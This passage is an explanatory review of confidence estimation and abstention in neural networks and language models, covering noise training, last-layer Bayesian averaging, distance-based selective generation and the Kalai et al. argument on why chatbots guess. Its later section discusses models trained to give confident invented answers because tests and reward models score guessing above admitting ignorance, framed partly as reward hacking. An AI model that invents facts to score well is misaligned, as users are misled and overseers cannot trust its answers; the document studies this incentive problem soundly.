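Another approach is to show the network unfamiliar input during training and penalise it for being confident. Hein and colleagues tried this with noise images, making half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurring them all. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and noise images. They trained the network to classify the real images correctly and to give every class equal probability for the noise images.

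In a stricter version, a program altered each noise image, within a fixed limit, to make the network as confident as possible. Training then penalised the network's confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of the network for ten kinds of object.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the same ten kinds | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
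| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| A hundred other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The training barely affected the network's error rate on familiar images, which stayed between 8.4 and 8.9 per cent. The training worked well for house numbers, which the network had never seen. But it did nothing for the hundred other kinds of object, presumably because photographs of objects have far more in common with one another than with noise. The digit network likewise remained 75.2 per cent confident, on average, when shown handwritten letters. Training on noise mainly helps with input that looks very different from the real examples, which is the easier kind to detect.

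Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass. With ordinary training, 78.3 per cent of the house numbers would also pass, but altered noise would reduce that to 11.8 per cent. For the hundred other kinds of object, the figure would hardly change, falling from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent.

When unfamiliar input is rare, most of even the improved detector's rejections can be false alarms. If one image in a hundred were a house number, then out of 10,000 images the detector would correctly reject 88 house numbers and wrongly reject 495 familiar images, so about 85 per cent of its rejections would be wrong. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more house numbers through.

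Better examples of unfamiliar input may help. Hein and colleagues mention a similar method, developed at the same time, that used large collections of real images instead of noise.

### Averaging over the last layer

Training normally produces one set of weights, although many slightly different sets would fit the examples almost as well. Their predictions may be similar near the examples but differ far from them. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of all plausible sets, with those that fit better counting for more. This takes a lot of computation for a whole network, so *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies averaging over only the last layer's weights.

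They represent the uncertainty about the last layer's weights by a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on the trained values. In a network with two classes, the gap between the logits then has an average *m* and a variance *v*. If *m* is positive, the confidence is approximately

$$\text{confidence}=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),\qquad \text{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

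With no uncertainty, *v* is zero and the formula gives the ordinary softmax confidence. A larger *v* brings the confidence closer to 50 per cent.

In the earlier ReLU network example, the gap between the logits was 0.3*t*, where *t* was the factor that multiplied the input. Let *m* be this gap, and let *v* be 0.04*t*², an invented figure.

| *t* | Ordinary confidence | Confidence after averaging |
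|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 95% | 87% |
| 30 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 92% |

Averaging hardly changes the confidence near the examples. Far away, *m* and the square root of *v* both grow in proportion to *t*, so the fraction in the formula levels off at

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.04\,\pi/8}}\approx 2.39$$

The sigmoid of 2.39 is about 0.92, so confidence never exceeds about 92 per cent in this direction. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a two-class ReLU network's confidence has an upper limit below 100 per cent in every direction, provided that the bell curve leaves some uncertainty about every combination of the last layer's weights.

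The method does not change accuracy, because *v* affects the size of the fraction but not its sign, so the same class still comes first. Developers can apply it to a finished network without retraining it. They centre the bell curve on the trained weights and estimate its width from how quickly the fit to the training examples worsens when the weights change. The proof covers only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues report that the method also reduced extreme confidence in experiments with more.

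A ceiling below 100 per cent may be too high to be useful. If *c* = 4*b*, the threshold for acting is 80 per cent, so software that relied on this example's averaged confidence would still act on very distant inputs. To lower the ceiling to 80 per cent, the variance would have to be about three times as large, 0.12*t*². The averaged confidence in this example also keeps rising with distance, so if all the training examples had a *t* below 3, the most distant inputs would get a higher confidence than any familiar one.

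This fits Ulmer and Cinà's proof that common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed value far from the training data. They also cite an earlier study of medical records in which such measures failed to identify clinically important groups of unfamiliar patients.

### Withholding poor summaries and translations

A language model that writes a summary makes a separate prediction for each token, so its confidence in the whole text is harder to define. One possible measure is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, the model sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

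Perplexity was a poor way to detect unfamiliar input. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its detection score was 42.4 per cent, worse than guessing. On average, the model assigned higher probabilities to its summaries of these unfamiliar articles than to its summaries of BBC articles.

Ren and colleagues therefore measured distance instead. While a model reads a text and writes a summary, it computes a vector for every token. They averaged the vectors for each summary and fitted a many-dimensional bell curve to the averages from 10,000 training examples. The distance of a new summary from the centre of the curve is

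$$D(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where *x* is the new average vector, μ is the centre, and Σ records how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. A given deviation counts for more in a direction where training vectors varied little. To allow for vectors that are merely unusual in general, they subtracted the distance from a second curve, fitted to the model's summaries of ordinary web pages.

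Suppose each vector is replaced by a single number. The training values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the web values average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A new value of 1 scores 1² − (3/2)² = −1.25, so it looks familiar. A value of 3 scores 3² − (1/2)² = 8.75, so it looks unfamiliar.

| Text to summarise | Detection score from perplexity | Detection score from distance |
|---|---|---|
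| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 42.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 66.5% | 96.2% |
| Stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.8% |

The calculation adds very little computing time because the model produces the vectors anyway, whereas an ensemble of five models would take about five times as long as one. But to do the calculation, the developer needs access to the model's internal vectors and a sample of its training data.

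A similar method for English to French translation failed to detect that legal texts were unfamiliar, and so did every other method that Ren and colleagues tried. None scored above about 51 per cent on these texts. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, which may be why the texts looked familiar. The failure did little harm because the model translated legal texts better than most of the other unfamiliar kinds.

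For this reason, Ren and colleagues also tried to predict quality directly. People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For BBC articles, perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 with quality and distance only 0.053. When the test also included articles and dialogues from elsewhere, distance had a correlation of 0.385 and perplexity 0.300. Ranking every summary by each score and adding the two ranks raised the correlation to 0.415. Distance helps to detect unfamiliar input, while perplexity is a better measure of how hard a familiar article is to summarise.

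Selective generation uses such a combined score to show the best outputs and withhold the rest. As the researchers increased the share of summaries withheld, the software withheld those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. It kept nearly all the summaries of BBC, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles until it was withholding about 30 per cent of the total. At almost every rate of withholding, the remaining summaries had a higher average rating with the combined score than with perplexity or distance alone. A correlation of 0.415 is far from perfect, so the software withholds some good summaries along with the bad ones.

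These were 2022 models built for a single task. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work for general language models too, but those models are trained on such varied data that it is less obvious what should count as far from it.

### Why language models guess

A chatbot can decline by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing discourage this answer. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each one invented a different title.

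The first part of their argument is about the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such facts, a calibrated model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

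These errors are avoidable in principle. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to all others. Later training could also teach a chatbot to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training has worked only partly because of how chatbots are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way.

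Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first declines to answer those 40, and the second guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with 4 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −80 |

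The model that guesses ranks first under the usual scoring, although more than a third of its answers are false. This gives companies that want a high ranking a reason to train their models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of

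$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is the same rule as for autocorrection, with *b* = 1 and *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 80 per cent gives a penalty of 4, and one of 75 per cent gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula). Stating the threshold matters because the right balance differs between uses. The same model could then answer freely when errors are cheap and decline more often when they are expensive, and testers could check whether it does.

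The proposal changes the incentive in tests, but training may also reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate chatbots' answers often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Developers train a reward model to imitate these ratings and then train the chatbot to score well with it, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. If so, new scoring rules for public tests would not be enough to stop chatbots from guessing.

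Another objection is that the argument does not show how much of the problem incentives cause. A chatbot may invent a fact because training rewarded guessing, or because it cannot tell that it lacks the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them by experiment. It sets out a test that compares requests about real but obscure works with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both, but the honest reply differs, so researchers can study incentives while keeping ability nearly constant.

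Some researchers hold that no scoring rule can completely solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a correct answer function on every possible input. The proof seems to contradict the example of the database program, but the definitions of hallucination differ. If any departure from the correct answer counts as a hallucination, then so does "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues count as a valid reply.

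A chatbot's ability to decline at the right time also depends on how well its probabilities reflect its chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after the first phase of training and less so after reinforcement learning, the later phase that rewards preferred answers. This suggests that the later training can make a model's probabilities less reliable. But the measurements cover only one older model, and a choice among four options is easier to score than a free answer.

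Search and extra reasoning do not remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that, under the usual scoring, a chatbot with a search engine still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Extra reasoning can reduce the need to guess. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

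### What users lose when a keyboard withholds suggestions

If ignoring a wrong next-word suggestion takes a tenth of the time that a right one saves, a keyboard saves time on average by showing any suggestion whose probability of being right is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. Showing suggestions that are usually wrong can therefore still be useful.

The following invented figures describe 1,000 predictions by a well-calibrated model. In total 160 are right, close to the share in Google's logged text.

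| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |

If a right suggestion gains one point and a wrong one loses a tenth of a point, showing every suggestion scores 76 points. Withholding those with 5 per cent confidence raises the score to 103. Withholding everything below 50 per cent would make the keyboard look more intelligent, because nearly all the wrong suggestions would disappear. But it would also remove 90 of the 160 right ones, so users would save less typing and the score would fall to 67.

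Google's Smart Reply and Apple's 2023 word prediction both held back many suggestions. A keyboard could also hide its suggestions when its model gives most of the probability to "some word that is not on the list", an entry that Google's 2018 software ignored. The model would have to learn when unlisted words are likely, and the keyboard would sometimes hide a common name that the user wanted.

A stricter threshold would remove more suggestions, including some good ones, for people who write in a dialect or use many unusual names, because the model is probably less confident about their text. In autocorrection, it would leave more of their names unchanged, but also more of everyone's typos. Swipe typing has no typed letters to keep, so the keyboard would have to show several candidates or leave a gap.
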